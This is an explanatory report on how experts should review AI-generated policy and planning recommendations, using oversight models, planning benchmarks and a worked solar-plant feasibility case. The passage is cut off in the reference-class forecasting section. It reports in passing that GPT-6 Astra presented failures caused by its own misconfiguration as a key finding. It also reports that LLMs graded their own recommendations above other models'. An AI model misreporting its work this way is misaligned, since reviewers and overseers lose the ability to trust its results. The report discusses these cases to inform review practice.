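# Expert review of AI-generated policy and planning recommendations: which judgements should stay with people, and why

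## What does it mean for an expert to review an AI-generated plan?

An AI-generated plan is a policy recommendation, programme or project proposal whose substance comes wholly or partly from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The system is usually a large language model (LLM), which has learned from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to instructions. Planning offices use LLMs mainly because they can produce in minutes a document that used to take a team weeks. An expert should review the document before anyone acts on it. The reviewer may be an engineer, a planner, an economist, a lawyer or an official from the district concerned.

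Because the definition refers to substance, a plan is AI-generated if an official asks an LLM for investment options and adopts one of them, even if the official then rewrites every sentence by hand. A plan that an official writes and an LLM only corrects for grammar is not AI-generated. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) draws a similar distinction, calling for fuller disclosure as the model's role moves from the expression of a text to its content.

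### Policy, plan and project

A policy recommendation sets out what a government should aim for and roughly how, such as by proposing that a province get more of its electricity from the sun. A plan, in the narrower sense, turns that aim into measures, with an order, a budget and a responsible body for each. A project is one undertaking on one site, such as a specific power plant and its line to a specific substation, which somebody has to design, pay for, build and run for decades.

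In an ordinary administration, turning a policy into a project takes years. An assembly or a minister adopts the policy. A planning office compares ways of carrying it out and puts some of them into a budget. For each item, the responsible body commissions surveys and a feasibility study, applies for permits, negotiates with lenders and signs contracts. Each step brings new information and another chance to drop the idea. If surveyors find that a field floods in spring, the responsible body may have to drop the solar project planned there, but the policy of building more solar power still stands.

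An LLM can set out the aim, the programme and the 50-megawatt plant in one document, in the same tone, without the surveys and negotiations that would normally have come between them. This may be useful as a first draft, but the reviewer now has to assess several kinds of claim at once, and evidence for one kind does little to support another. For example, a national study showing that solar power is cheap is not evidence that the nearest substation has room for more of it.

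### How an LLM writes such a text

According to Fourie and colleagues, developers first train the model to predict next or missing words across billions or trillions of examples, most of them from the internet. The developers then train it further on smaller datasets for particular tasks, and finally adjust it towards human preferences and safety requirements.

To write a plan, the trained model splits its instructions into tokens, which are common word fragments or symbols, and converts them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning in context. It uses these numbers to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Because the pick usually involves some chance, the same request can produce a different plan the second time.

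Suppose a model drafting a plan has written "the plant will run at" and must now give a percentage. Many documents about solar plants contain figures near 20%, so the model is likely to write a figure near 20%, and it may well be right. But if the model is working from its training alone, it bases the number on what people have written about solar plants in general, not on measurements of sunshine at the site. Fourie and colleagues add that the output will largely lack whatever the training text lacks, and that the training text of many commercial models comes mostly from a small number of languages and countries. It is therefore hard for these models to plan for a province that little has been written about.

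In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first searches a collection of documents, such as the province's grid studies and land records, for passages relevant to the request. It adds those passages to the model's input alongside the instructions, and the model then writes its answer from them, token by token as before. This is a considerable improvement, because the 20% can now come from a solar survey, with a reference that the reviewer can open. Still, the search may miss the right document or return an outdated one, and the model may cite a real document that does not support its claim.

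The instructions given to the AI also shape its plan. RAND's *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025) recommends prompts modelled on operations research, the mathematics of using limited resources well, and illustrates them with a case on reducing violent crime. Such prompts can bring a policy draft closer to the stated objectives, the needs of those affected and the available resources, but this does not make its facts correct.

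Good prose is a poor guide to whether anyone has checked the facts. When an engineer writes that a bridge carries 40 tonnes, the engineer has usually looked it up, because that is part of the job and inventing the figure could end a career. Readers have therefore learned to treat specific, orderly writing as a sign that the writer checked. An LLM writes this way whether or not its figures come from any document. Fourie and colleagues note that this can make it difficult to detect the LLM's errors, which include wholly fabricated sources and figures. Official documents with invented references have already reached the public. Current systems get a great deal right, but readers can't tell from the writing alone whether a given figure is correct.

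### Government uses in 2025 and 2026

In the case that has drawn the most attention, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft federal transport regulations with Gemini, Google's LLM. Its reporters had seen internal records and meeting notes and interviewed six staff members. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees in December 2025, a presenter estimated that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Given a topic from the audience, Gemini produced something that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a rule it intends to make. One attendee recalled that the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later spoke of getting a draft rule in 20 minutes and a complete package within 30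 days, and, according to the meeting notes, said, "We want good enough."

The official record supports part of this account. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, part of its October 2025 AI strategy, presents "AI-assisted rulemaking" as a way to reduce regulatory burden and lists a tool that sorts and condenses public comments. The document does not connect Gemini with the drafting of rules. The evidence for the Gemini plan comes from internal records and staff accounts. The department did not answer ProPublica's request for comment, and an April 2026 law-journal article, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, still described the plan as something the department was "reportedly" preparing. The claim that AI had already drafted an unpublished aviation rule comes from one employee.

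Under the plan as the presenter described it, the department's staff would do the remaining 10% to 20% of the work, which one of them told ProPublica would amount to proofreading. The department also had fewer people to do it, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys.

Agencies also use AI for more modest tasks. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analyses public comments with a generative AI tool, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, a digest of a Bloomberg story from August 2026. In the digest, former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions in which AI played a part. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, describes a related worry that agencies will find it harder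 to explain and defend their decisions. The National Academies' *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* (2025) lists an enterprise version of ChatGPT in Pennsylvania, an AI agent in New Jersey and a custom tool called BidBot in Boston. This list does not show how many plans officials have drafted with the tools.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three terms describe people's role in overseeing such a system. Ethics guidelines published by a European Commission expert group in 2019 did much to popularise them. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or change the AI's output before it takes effect. *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces the guidelines' broader definition, which requires only that a person be able to intervene in every decision the system makes. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors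 it and can intervene. With a human in command, people decide whether to use the system at all, and for what, when and how.

A province could have all three kinds of oversight at once. Its government decides that the planning office may use an LLM for investment proposals but not for land disputes (in command). An engineer must approve each proposal before it goes to the cabinet (in the loop). The system also updates a public table of project dates every night, and a clerk watches for odd entries and can switch the system off (on the loop).

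Writers draw the boundaries between these arrangements differently. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) recommend a human in the loop for high and medium risk and a human on the loop for low risk, such as processing non-serious side effects in clinical trials. The definitions do not depend on this recommendation. Their example of human in command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the AI's predictions of safety risks in a trial, which is hard to distinguish from human in the loop. It seems clearer to keep "in command" for decisions about the system itself.

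Choosing between these arrangements is a current question in government. Justin Ubert, a technology official at the US Federal Transit Administration, told an AI summit in January 2026 that many people regard humans as a "choke point". ProPublica reported that he expected people eventually to shift to monitoring exchanges between AI systems. In the terms above, they would move from in the loop to on the loop.

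The name of an oversight arrangement does not guarantee that it works. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, holds that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on its design and practice, and that riskier uses need more formal and robust procedures. A reviewer can have a formal role in the process and still approve whatever arrives, for example through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Legislators have moved the obligations for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

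### Verifying, judging, authorising

An expert asked to review an AI-generated plan may be asked to verify facts, judge a proposal or authorise an action. Verifying a fact means comparing a statement with evidence, such as the land register, a supplier's quotation or the original of a cited study. Two competent reviewers with the same evidence should reach the same answer. Judging a proposal means deciding whether it is a good idea given the facts, the forecasts and the aims, and two competent reviewers may disagree without either having made a mistake. Authorising an action means committing money, land or legal force to it and answering for the result. This requires a mandate as well as expertise, so an economist who is right about every aspect of a power plant still has no authority to spend the province's money on it.

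Official rules often combine these tasks. The U.S. Department of Transportation's AI policy (2026) requires that "a qualified and responsible employee" review and validate AI results for any final action document. "Validate" suggests verification, "qualified" suggests judgement and "responsible" suggests authority, and one employee may not be able to supply all three. The policy also doesn't define "final action document", so it is unclear whether the term covers a proposed rule, the kind of text that Gemini produced at the demonstration. By default, the record of the review is also short-lived, because the department automatically deletes prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must move anything that counts as an official record into a separate system.

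Fourie and colleagues separate the tasks more clearly. Under "rigour", they want people to verify the model's information against original sources and test it with human expertise. Under "accountability", they want a named person to answer for each decision the model contributed to. They applied these requirements to their own paper. An LLM helped them collect and synthesise sources and wrote the first draft of their summary table, and they state that they verified the factual claims and take responsibility for the content.

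### A 50 MW solar plant

In a fictional province, the planning office has received an AI-generated plan that recommends a solar plant and its grid connection, based on the following figures.

| Item | Figure in the plan |
|---|---|
| Maximum output | 50 MW |
| Cost, including the grid connection | $50 million |
| Average output | 20% of maximum |
| Electricity per year | 87,600 MWh |
| Selling price | $60 per MWh |
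| Operating costs | $0.8 million a year |
| Life | 25 years |
| Left each year before financing | $4.456 million |

A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy that one megawatt (MW) of output delivers in an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so 50 MW of capacity averaging 20% of its maximum output produces 50 × 8,760 × 0.20 = 87,600 MWh a year. At $60 per MWh, that brings in $5.256 million, or $4.456 million after operating costs. "Before financing" means that interest, loan repayments and any return to investors must still come out of this sum.

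The arithmetic is correct, and a reviewer can confirm that in a few minutes without knowing where the province is. The inputs are another matter, since each is a claim about a site, a market or a contract. Some of the questions they raise call mainly for verification:

- Does the 20% come from measurements at the site, from a regional map or from plants elsewhere?
- Do suppliers' quotations support the $50 million, and does the sum cover everything between the plant and the substation?
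- Does the grid have room for 50 MW at that point, and who has confirmed it?
- Who owns the land, and who uses it now?
- How old are the documents behind the plan, and do they agree with each other?

Others call for judgement:

- Can the responsible bodies get the plant built and connected on time, with the staff and contractors they have?
- Will a buyer pay $60 per MWh, and for how many of the 25 years?
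- Is $0.8 million a year enough to run and repair the plant?
- Does $4.456 million a year cover the payments to lenders, with enough left over to make the investment worthwhile?
- Does the plant suit the place and the people who live there?
- Would the same $50 million do more good in some other use?

The rest concern authority:

- Who may commit the province's money and land, and under which law?
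- Who can refuse, and does that person see the plan early enough for a refusal to matter?
- Who answers for the result if the plant stands finished but unconnected?

A question can move to a different group when the evidence changes. A price of $60 is a forecast if there is no contract. Once a buyer has signed a 25-year contract at $60, a lawyer can verify the price from the document, but whether the buyer can keep paying is still a matter of judgement.

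## How good are AI-generated policy and planning recommendations?

A reviewer who knew where AI-generated plans usually go wrong could spend more time on those parts and less on the rest. Researchers have looked for these weak points by giving LLMs planning exam questions, asking experts to rank or grade recommendations, and comparing a model's account of a policy with an official's. Nobody in these studies carried out a recommendation to see what happened. The results show what experts think of a text, which is useful, but they don't show whether a recommendation would work. For example, three experts could approve a plan for a solar plant that is built but never connected to the grid.

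### An examination in urban planning

In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 LLMs on Urban Planning Bench (UPBench), a set of 405 scenarios they built in a Chinese and a US version. They drew on preparation material for the American planners' certification exam, 2,150 questions from the Chinese exam, and graduate curricula. They drafted the scenarios with the help of an LLM, and five experts reviewed the drafts. For the US version, the team replaced Chinese institutions with American ones with similar functions. For example, China's four planning documents and permits became the American sequence of conditional use permit, site plan approval, subdivision plat and building permit.

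The scenarios cover four areas of knowledge: the principles of planning, its links with other disciplines, its governance and its practice. They also fall into five levels, each with its own kind of question. Deng and colleagues adapted these levels from Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort questions from simple recall up to evaluation.

| Level | What the model has to do | Mean of 25 models | Claude Haiku 4.5, US version | Gemini 2.5 Flash, US version |
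|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Pick the one correct statement | 89.6% | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| Understand | Pick every correct statement in a list | 55.3% | 67.9% | 88.9% |
| Apply | Solve a described planning problem | 76.2% | 98.8% | 88.9% |
| Analyze | Decide whether a claim about planning is valid | 81.8% | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| Evaluate | Supply the technical term for a described phenomenon | 37.9% | 71.6% | 82.7% |

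The means cover both versions of the test. The descriptions follow the paper's account of its design, but its appendix lists a true-or-false claim under Apply, so the question types described for Apply and Analyze may be swapped.

The models did much better at Analyze than at Understand, even though one would expect scores to fall steadily from Remember to Evaluate. Deng and colleagues infer that LLMs can repeat facts and assemble a plausible analysis but struggle to explain how concepts relate to each other. The kind of question may explain part of this result. A model guessing at random would be right half the time on a true-or-false claim, but only one time in 15 when it has to tick every correct statement in a list of four. The researchers adjusted for how difficult experts found the questions, but this may not remove the effect of guessing.

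The marking also adds some uncertainty. According to the design, a second LLM marked the answers at the first three levels and a panel of five planners and academics marked the rest. The team compared the LLM's marks with the panel's on a sample of 60 scenarios, using nine versions of the marking instructions. The best version gave a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean the LLM and the panel ranked the answers identically. This is probably good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but a difference of two or three points means little.

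Deng and colleagues also read the answers and named four typical failures:

- **Regulatory hallucination.** The model states a requirement, standard or legal citation that does not exist, usually a blend of real rules from different places or periods.
- **Conceptual conflation.** The model treats related concepts as if they were the same. Some models accepted the statement that medieval European towns developed through functional zoning, which is a modern idea.
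- **Wickedness paralysis.** The name refers to "wicked" problems, in which legitimate values conflict and no answer is simply correct. Asked about a zoning exception that set the preservation of a neighbourhood against affordable housing, models typically listed every consideration and concluded that the decision should balance them all.
- **Phronetic deficit.** Phronesis is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. The answers mention the right considerations and the right literature, but the experts missed a sense of what would work in the situation.

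Regulatory hallucination is probably the most dangerous of these for a reviewer, because the error reads as if someone who knows the law wrote it. The solar plan, for example, might include a permit that doesn't exist in the province's law but has a plausible name and a 60-day deadline. Only a reviewer who knows that law, or looks it up, will notice.

The published examples support some of the four types better than others. The main example of regulatory hallucination is a true-or-false claim that small towns grow without clear planning guidance. Several weaker models answered "true", which is wrong given China's policies for towns, but none of them invented a regulation. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini answered correctly. Deng and colleagues call regulatory hallucination the most frequent failure but give no count, so it is hard to say how often a reviewer should expect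 it, or whether it much affected the strongest models tested.

### Does planning judgement resist AI?

Deng and colleagues would give AI tasks such as literature reviews and scenario generation, and let it draft applied work for planners to verify and revise. They would not use it to interpret regulations, settle conflicts of values or plan implementation. They think these last limits come from the structure of planning knowledge, not only from the shortcomings of current systems. This may be sensible advice, but their scores do little to support it.

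The lowest score, 37.9%, looks like a failure of judgement mainly because the level is called "Evaluate". Deng and colleagues write that this level tests practical wisdom most directly, but their example describes a city with several loosely connected centres and asks for the name of the theory, "multiple nuclei model". A planner could know the term and still recommend a bad site for a power plant, or could have forgotten it and still judge sites well.

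The choice of models also matters. Of the 25, 22 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with about half a billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The other three were smaller, cheaper versions of commercial systems. Deng and colleagues had good reasons for this choice, because others can repeat the test and an agency with confidential data may prefer to run a model on its own computers. They also acknowledge that leading models would probably score higher. If planning knowledge itself were the obstacle, better models should struggle too, but on the US questions they mostly did not. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.9% at Understand and 82.7% at Evaluate, the two levels where the average model did worst.

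The models scored lowest on practice, but not by the wide margin one would expect if practice were especially hard for AI. They averaged 69.3% on links with other disciplines, 68.8% on governance, 67.6% on principles and 65.6% on practice, a range of 3.7 points. Governance came second, although Deng and colleagues group it with practice as an area that depends on practical wisdom.

In a chart comparing their original results with verified data, Deng and colleagues report that all four original figures were too low, by as much as 17.4 points for practice. The original score for practice was therefore 48.2%, and the gap between the best and worst areas was about 24 points. However, the original figures cannot all have been too low, because the highest, 72.4%, exceeds every corrected one. Deng and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the correction, but the paper's conclusion would fit the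 original gap of 24 points much better than the corrected gap of 3.7.

The remaining evidence is the opinion of a panel of five experts, who found the answers weakest on analysing stakeholders, ordering the steps of implementation and negotiating. A reviewer should take this seriously, but five people's views of mostly small models cannot show that larger ones would fail in the same way. Larger models would still lack unwritten knowledge of a place, because a model cannot learn from text what nobody has written down.

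### US and Chinese questions

On average the models scored 3.2 points higher on the US version. The difference was 13.6 points for models from US developers, while models from Chinese developers scored 1.7 points higher on the Chinese version. Deng and colleagues attribute these differences to gaps in the training data. Such gaps would also affect a plan for the little-documented fictional province.

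Three of the eight US models account for most of the average difference. The difference was 43.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 25 and 24 for the small models Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B. For the other five, it was between 1.3 and 4.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the correct statement in only 40.7% of the Chinese recall questions, while the smallest model tested did so in 65.4%. It seems unlikely that Google's model is that much weaker on Chinese planning. A technical fault in collecting or reading its Chinese answers could also explain the low score.

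The two versions are also not fully separate, because the claim about small towns comes from the English set but the correct answer depends on Chinese policy. The test supports the advice to expect worse answers where the model was trained on less material. It does not show how much worse, and a great deal has been written about both China and the United States.

### Experts rank human and AI recommendations

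In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) asked models for recommendations, which is closer to the work of a planning office. They selected ten papers from a 2024 volume of a Chinese social security journal, on subjects such as pensions, care for disabled elderly people and insurance for delivery riders, and removed the policy recommendations. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 then read the rest of each paper and wrote their own recommendations, without internet access. Three experts ranked these alongside the original recommendations without knowing who had written which.

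DeepSeek-R1 came first on nine of the ten papers and second on the other. GPT-4o came last on nine. The human researchers usually came second, but they came first on the paper about care for disabled elderly people. They proposed support for the whole family, while GPT-4o mostly proposed more of the existing services and a campaign to promote filial piety.

In the paper on delivery riders, the experts liked the numbers and timetable in DeepSeek-R1's recommendations. The human authors proposed a tiered system in which low earners would join one insurance scheme and higher earners another. DeepSeek-R1 added that riders earning less than 60% of the local average wage would pay pension contributions on a reduced base, and that companies that evaded their duties as employers would be fined two to three times the contributions they owed. It also set out a timetable of short-, medium- and long-term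 steps, which the human version lacked.

DeepSeek-R1's output also included its own feasibility assessment. According to this assessment, the cost to the state would be controllable because more people would pay into the system, and resistance would be limited because the delivery platforms could absorb some of the cost through economies of scale. The published comparison contains no calculation for either claim. An AI-generated plan for the solar plant could easily include a similar paragraph, and a reviewer should treat it as two more claims to check, even if it appears under the heading "Feasibility assessment".

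In their written comments, the experts rated DeepSeek-R1 above the human researchers for systematic design, innovation, concrete measures and numerical targets, but below them for practicability, quick results and control of costs and risks. Its proposals tended to need cooperation between many departments, cost more and meet more resistance. Ke and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble balancing the interests of different groups and controlling fiscal risk. GPT-4o had related problems. It proposed higher benefits for disabled elderly people without saying where the money would come from. It also proposed more care staff, although the country was already 3 million short, according to Ke and colleagues.

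The experts ranked DeepSeek-R1 first even though they thought its proposals would be harder to fund and carry out. These judgements are compatible because a ranking reflects an overall impression, and a recommendation can rank first for its completeness and detail despite a defect that would stop the project. An administration that approves whichever draft its experts prefer could therefore approve something it can't afford.

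There are reasons to be cautious about the ranking. The human authors had written in paragraphs and the models in bullet points, so Ke and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to condense the human text into bullet points, and other experts checked that the meaning hadn't changed. This made it harder for the judges to guess who had written what, but it also removed much of the human authors' reasoning and meant that one of the models being ranked had edited the text it was competing against. The models also had a considerable advantage over a model writing a plan from scratch, because human researchers had already collected and analysed the evidence.

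Ke and colleagues take DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4o as a sign that training on local material helps. It may, but DeepSeek-R1 also reasons at length before answering, while GPT-4o does not, and ten papers and two models are too few to separate the two explanations. Newer models have superseded both.

### Relevant, well written and not always usable

Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, asked experts to grade recommendations instead of ranking them. They collected 493 recommendations from 110 reports on care homes in the UK, foster care and adoption in the US, and serious incidents involving children in the UK. For each report, two people extracted the evidence behind each recommendation. Three LLMs then wrote their own recommendations from that evidence, and five experts graded a sample of GPT-4o's.

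On a scale from 1 to 3, GPT-4o averaged between 2.75 and 2.97 for fluency and coherence and about 2.8 for relevance to the evidence. The experts judged about 60% of its recommendations actionable, meaning that they had a practical application and could form part of a policy. The quality of the writing was again a poor guide to whether anyone could use the advice.

Edwards and colleagues call the 60% promising. It may be, but that is hard to judge because they didn't test how many of the human recommendations the experts would have called actionable. The experts also agreed with each other less than one might hope. More importantly for reviewers, nobody graded whether a recommendation was feasible within a particular institution, which Edwards and colleagues leave to future work. For example, "Confirm the capacity of the substation before signing the construction contract" is clearly actionable,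 but it may not be feasible if the province's grid company has no engineer who can do it this year.

They also tested whether LLMs could grade the recommendations. GPT-4o and Cohere's model both gave their own recommendations higher marks than other models', and no automated measure agreed closely with the experts. If a planning office asks an LLM to grade a plan that the same LLM wrote, it should not treat a high mark as a second opinion.

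### Stating what a policy is for

A model has to interpret existing policies correctly before it can recommend anything. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability using a survey of science and innovation policy run by the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). National experts normally fill in the survey by choosing labels for each initiative's instruments, target groups and themes and describing its content and objectives. The researchers had GPT-4o do the same for 845 initiatives in six countries, using web pages the experts had cited. The experiment cost €446.84, or about 53 cents per initiative.

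Their main result is agreement of 84% to 95% on the labels. This is a lenient measure, because it counts an initiative as a match if the model and the human expert had at least one label in common. If an expert chose four target groups and the model found one of them and added five wrong ones, the initiative would still count as a match. GPT-4o also used more labels than the experts did, on average 2.8 instruments per initiative against 1.5, which makes a match more likely. Agreement was highest for narrowly defined labels, such as tax relief for companies that invest in research, and lowest for broad ones.

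Another run of GPT-4o compared the model's free-text answers with the expert's. For descriptions, overlap was high in 74% of cases. For objectives, it was high in 41% of cases and absent in about 36%. Cole and colleagues explain that the model tended to describe implementation steps, while the experts described broader aims. Some of these differences are in emphasis and are not errors.

The difference still matters to a planning office, because a project makes sense only in relation to its aim. Suppose the province wants the solar plant so that its hospital stops losing power. An AI-generated summary may give the objective as "install 50 MW of solar capacity by 2029". That is only a step towards the aim, and the plant could meet that target while the hospital kept losing power. Reviewers should therefore compare the plan's stated objective with the decision or document that started the project.

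The test also left out initiatives with too little usable material on the web. Only 41% of initiatives in Türkiye and 68% in Germany had enough. The results apply to policies that governments have documented well online, which are easier for a model.

### Current models at real work

All the policy and planning studies so far used models that are now out of date. The closest evidence on current models comes from a different kind of work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, has been giving models tasks from its own staff's work and grading the models as it would grade an employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had roughly the information a new employee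 would have, and one attempt at each task without human help.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as a failure, since Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work that involved judgement. This fits what Ke and colleagues found with much older models, although the tasks were quite different.

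One mistake especially relevant to reviewers came from a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra had to run on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The equivalent in the solar plan would be treating a month of zero readings from a broken sensor as evidence of a cloudy site. The calculation that follows could be flawless, so to catch the mistake a reviewer has to look at the readings and notice that they are odd.

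Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A top rank on such an index therefore doesn't show that a planning office can skip reviewing a model's work.

AI systems still score low on freelance work, but they are improving fast. The Remote Labor Index covers real commissions, including architecture and computer-aided design, and measures how often human judges find an AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best system scored 2.5% when the index first appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about twice that of Claude Opus 4.8.

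These are better guides to current models than UPBench is, but they provide little evidence about public planning. Epoch's tasks come from a small research organisation with its own standards. Some new tests deliberately exclude government. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks in fields such as finance, law and hardware design. They omitted government and real estate to focus on the fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most.

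### Which weaknesses have shrunk?

Gaps in textbook knowledge have shrunk the most. The better 2025 models in UPBench already had few of them on the US questions. A reviewer in a well-documented country probably no longer needs to spend much time checking whether an AI-generated plan uses planning concepts correctly, but this is still worth checking for a country with little published material.

Recommendations have also become less vague. GPT-4o's recommendations on social security were often close to slogans, while DeepSeek-R1's included percentages, fines and deadlines. Such details make a plan easier to check, because a reviewer can compare a figure with evidence but can do little with a phrase like "strengthen support". They also make an unsupported plan look better.

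AI now does some routine tasks well enough that a person doesn't have to redo them. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Hong and colleagues say that Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Models have probably also improved at designing experiments and interpreting the results, but those in Epoch's October round still fell short at both.

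These studies offer only old evidence on other weaknesses. They did not test whether current models invent planning regulations, underestimate the cost of a social programme, overlook the groups that would resist it or confuse a policy's aim with its steps. Newer models may do much better on all of these. It would be a mistake to tell reviewers that AI cannot avoid these errors, or to drop the checks because models have improved at mathematics or coding.

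Deng and colleagues observed a reluctance to take a position, but a current model will usually recommend one option and defend it if a planning office instructs it to. However, a test of the model's ability cannot settle whether it should be making such a choice for the province.

A planning office could test the rest itself by adapting Ke and colleagues' method to its own finished projects. It would give a current model the documents that existed before the decision, ask for a plan, and compare the plan's costs, dates and predicted objections with what happened. The office would have to choose projects that are unlikely to be in the model's training data, since otherwise the plan might draw on the actual outcome. Ten old projects would be too few to produce a reliable error rate, but they could reveal repeated errors, such as leaving out the cost of the line to the substation.

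## Can the project be built as the plan says?

A project is feasible if the responsible bodies can build it on its site, on time, and keep it running. The solar plan assumes that they can. Engineers and planners test this in a feasibility review, which for a 50 MW plant would cover at least the following:

- Site and ground: surveyors measure slope, shade and flood levels, and drilling shows whether the soil will hold the steel posts under the panels.
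- Grid connection: the grid company works out whether its lines and substation can take another 50 MW, what it would have to reinforce and who would pay.
- Permits: the reviewer lists each permit, the office that issues it, the documents that office requires and how long it took over recent applications.
- Land rights: the developer needs the site for 25 years, a strip of land for the power line and a road that lorries can use. The land register names the owners, but not always the people who graze animals there.
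- Procurement: public bodies usually have to invite bids and allow time for appeals, so a plan that names a supplier and starts work next month may break the law.
- Labour and equipment: somebody must have the crews, cranes, panels and transformers available when the schedule calls for them. A large transformer can take much longer to arrive than the panels.
- The responsible body: the reviewer asks whether the province's energy office has enough staff to manage the contract, has finished anything similar and can maintain the plant afterwards.

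Any one of these can stop the plant. An excellent site doesn't make up for a missing grid connection, so averaging the findings into a single score would be a mistake.

### National plans and single sites

An LLM that recommends solar power may have good national evidence for it. Some of this evidence comes from energy systems models, which governments use to compare ways of supplying a country with energy. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* that such models often only partly represent land-use limits, public acceptance and infrastructure expansion. If a study does not make its limits clear, its projections "can be mistaken for evidence of feasibility". The models have also been too pessimistic about solar power, which they largely left out at the turn of the century and which is now central to energy planning.

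A national recommendation can work even if it fails in many places. Suppose a country needs 40 solar plants and has 60 promising sites. Twenty of the sites could be unusable because they flood, their owners won't sell, or they are too far from a substation, and the national plan would still work. But the province is considering only one site, and the national plan doesn't show whether that site is one of the 20.

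Governments never carry out many of the measures they plan. Martínez Görbig and colleagues report in the poster *Can AI Support Climate Planning?* that municipalities implement less than half of their planned climate actions, according to data from the Global Covenant of Mayors, an alliance of cities working on climate policy. Some of the other actions may have been late or not yet due, so the figure doesn't show how many failed, but it is still a good reason to ask what happened to the province's earlier plans.

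Proposed power plants often drop out while waiting to connect to the grid. In 2023, projects totalling more than 2,600 GW of generation and storage capacity were waiting for a connection in the United States, according to figures that Shamseldein (2026) cites in *Grid-Mind*. The average length of a connection study had grown from 2.1 to 5.0 years, and in some regions more than 80% of projects withdrew. Developers probably never expected to build some of these projects.

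### Five approvals

Before construction can start, the solar plant might need a land agreement, an environmental permit, a building permit, a route for the power line and a grid connection agreement. If each has an 85% chance of arriving on time, a plan could fairly describe each one as likely. But if the approvals are independent, the chance that all five arrive on time is only

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.44, or 44%.

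The plan could therefore be right about every approval and still give a starting date that the province will probably miss. For an 85% chance that all five approvals arrive on time, each would need about a 97% chance of doing so. Elder and colleagues make a similar calculation for energy models. With 15 independent, normally distributed variables, there is about an even chance that at least one will be more than two standard deviations from its expected value.

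But approvals are rarely independent. The same understaffed office may handle several of them, or one flawed environmental study may delay them all. For example, there might be a 10% chance of a hiring freeze that would delay all five approvals. Without a freeze, each would have a 94.4% chance of arriving on time, independently of the others. Each approval would still have an 85% chance overall, but the chance of getting all five on time would rise to 68% (0.90 × 0.9444⁵).

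This dependence also makes it far more likely that all five approvals will be late. That would happen in fewer than one in 10,000 projects if the approvals were independent, but in at least one in ten with the possible freeze. If the approvals were always late together, the chance of starting on time would be 85%.

Dependence between approvals can also lower the chance that all five arrive on time below 44%. An official may speed up one permit by putting another aside, so delays tend to fall on different approvals. If no two delays ever coincided, the five 15% chances of delay would add up to 75%, leaving a 25% chance that everything arrives on time. So when each approval has an 85% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five do could be anywhere from 25% to 85%.

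The meaning of the 85% also changes if the approvals come in sequence. For example, the grid company may refuse to start its study until the developer has the land. If 85% is the chance that each approval is on time when all the earlier ones were, multiplying gives a 44% chance that all five are on time, whether or not they are independent. A reviewer should ask what the percentage assumes, where it came from and which approvals depend on the same office or document. Delays matter because a finished plant that waits a year for its connection loses $5.256 million in sales while interest continues to build up.

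### What happened to similar projects?

A project team usually estimates cost and time by adding up the tasks it can foresee. This leaves out problems that nobody foresaw. Reference-class forecasting instead uses the record of similar finished projects. For cost, it works as follows:

1. Choose a group of finished projects similar to the planned one, such as solar plants of a comparable size.
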